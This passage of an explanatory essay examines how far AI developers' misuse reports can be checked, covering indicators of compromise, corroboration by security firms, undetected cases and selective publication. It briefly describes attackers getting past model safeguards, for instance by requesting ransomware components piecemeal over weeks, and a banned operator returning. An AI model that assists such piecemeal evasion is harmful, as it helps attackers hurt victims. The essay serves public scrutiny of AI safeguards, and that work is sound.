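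Banning an account also doesn't undo work the user has already finished. A consultant in Mali used Claude to help build a surveillance platform that monitors about 25 million SIM cards for the state intelligence service. The platform runs on local computers with a local model, so closing the consultant's Claude account didn't shut it down.

### Checking the developers' evidence

Only the developer has the conversations, so readers must take its word for what the model did. One X user quoted by The National (2026) complained that Anthropic makes claims that "cannot be verified" and that the media repeat them without asking meaningful questions. The complaint is largely fair for the November 2025 report, although an anonymous post is not an expert critique. The report contained no indicators of compromise, which are technical traces, such as internet addresses and malware names, that other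 defenders can use to look for the same attacker. Anthropic said it had informed the authorities, industry partners and affected organisations where appropriate, which may have helped the victims but gave the public nothing to check. The prompts and ransom notes in the August 2025 report were simulated examples.

The September 2026 report is easier to check because it lists domains, addresses and account names for many of the cases, which other companies can compare with their own records. Some cases also have independent support. Anthropic notes that Microsoft published its own report in July on the Russian espionage group's method of attacking hotel guests. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes accounts whose activity overlapped with two groups that the security firms Proofpoint and Volexity were tracking separately. In at least one case, someone had reportedly used the email address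 behind a ChatGPT account to send phishing messages.

This corroboration is good evidence that the attackers were real, but much weaker evidence of how much the models helped them, because a security firm examining a victim's network sees the malware and not the prompts that produced it. To confirm a claim that a model did 80 to 90 percent of the work, an outside investigator would need access to the developer's records.

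### The missing cases

A documented misuse case proves that safeguards failed at least once and can reveal what the attacker wanted from the model, but it can't show how often safeguards fail. Anthropic's 832 bans imply about 1,040 accounts misusing Claude for hacking if it detects 80 percent of them, or 10,400 if it detects 8 percent. The number of bans is consistent with either rate.

The same uncertainty affects trends in reported misuse. If misuse stayed constant while the share that investigators caught rose from 10 to 20 percent, the number of known cases would double, and readers could mistake better detection for an increase in misuse. A fall in reported cases could likewise mean that attackers had given up or that they had learned to avoid detection.

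Detected cases also differ from undetected ones. A person who openly asks for ransomware is easier to catch than one who requests its parts over several weeks, so the records probably overrepresent clumsy attackers. They also rarely include people who gave up after a first refusal, although these are the safeguards' clearest successes. Zhipu's retreat from Fable was discovered only because Anthropic was already investigating the company.

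The developer then chooses which of the detected cases to publish. Anthropic says that its examples "aren't typical misuse" and that it picked the most notable and novel ones. This makes sense for warning other defenders, but it means that the share of published cases involving spies or highly autonomous agents can't be used to estimate how common they are in misuse generally. Publishing dramatic cases and bans may also serve the company by advertising its model's abilities and its investigators' work. But Anthropic also published several embarrassing failures it could have withheld, including the banned operator who was back within days.
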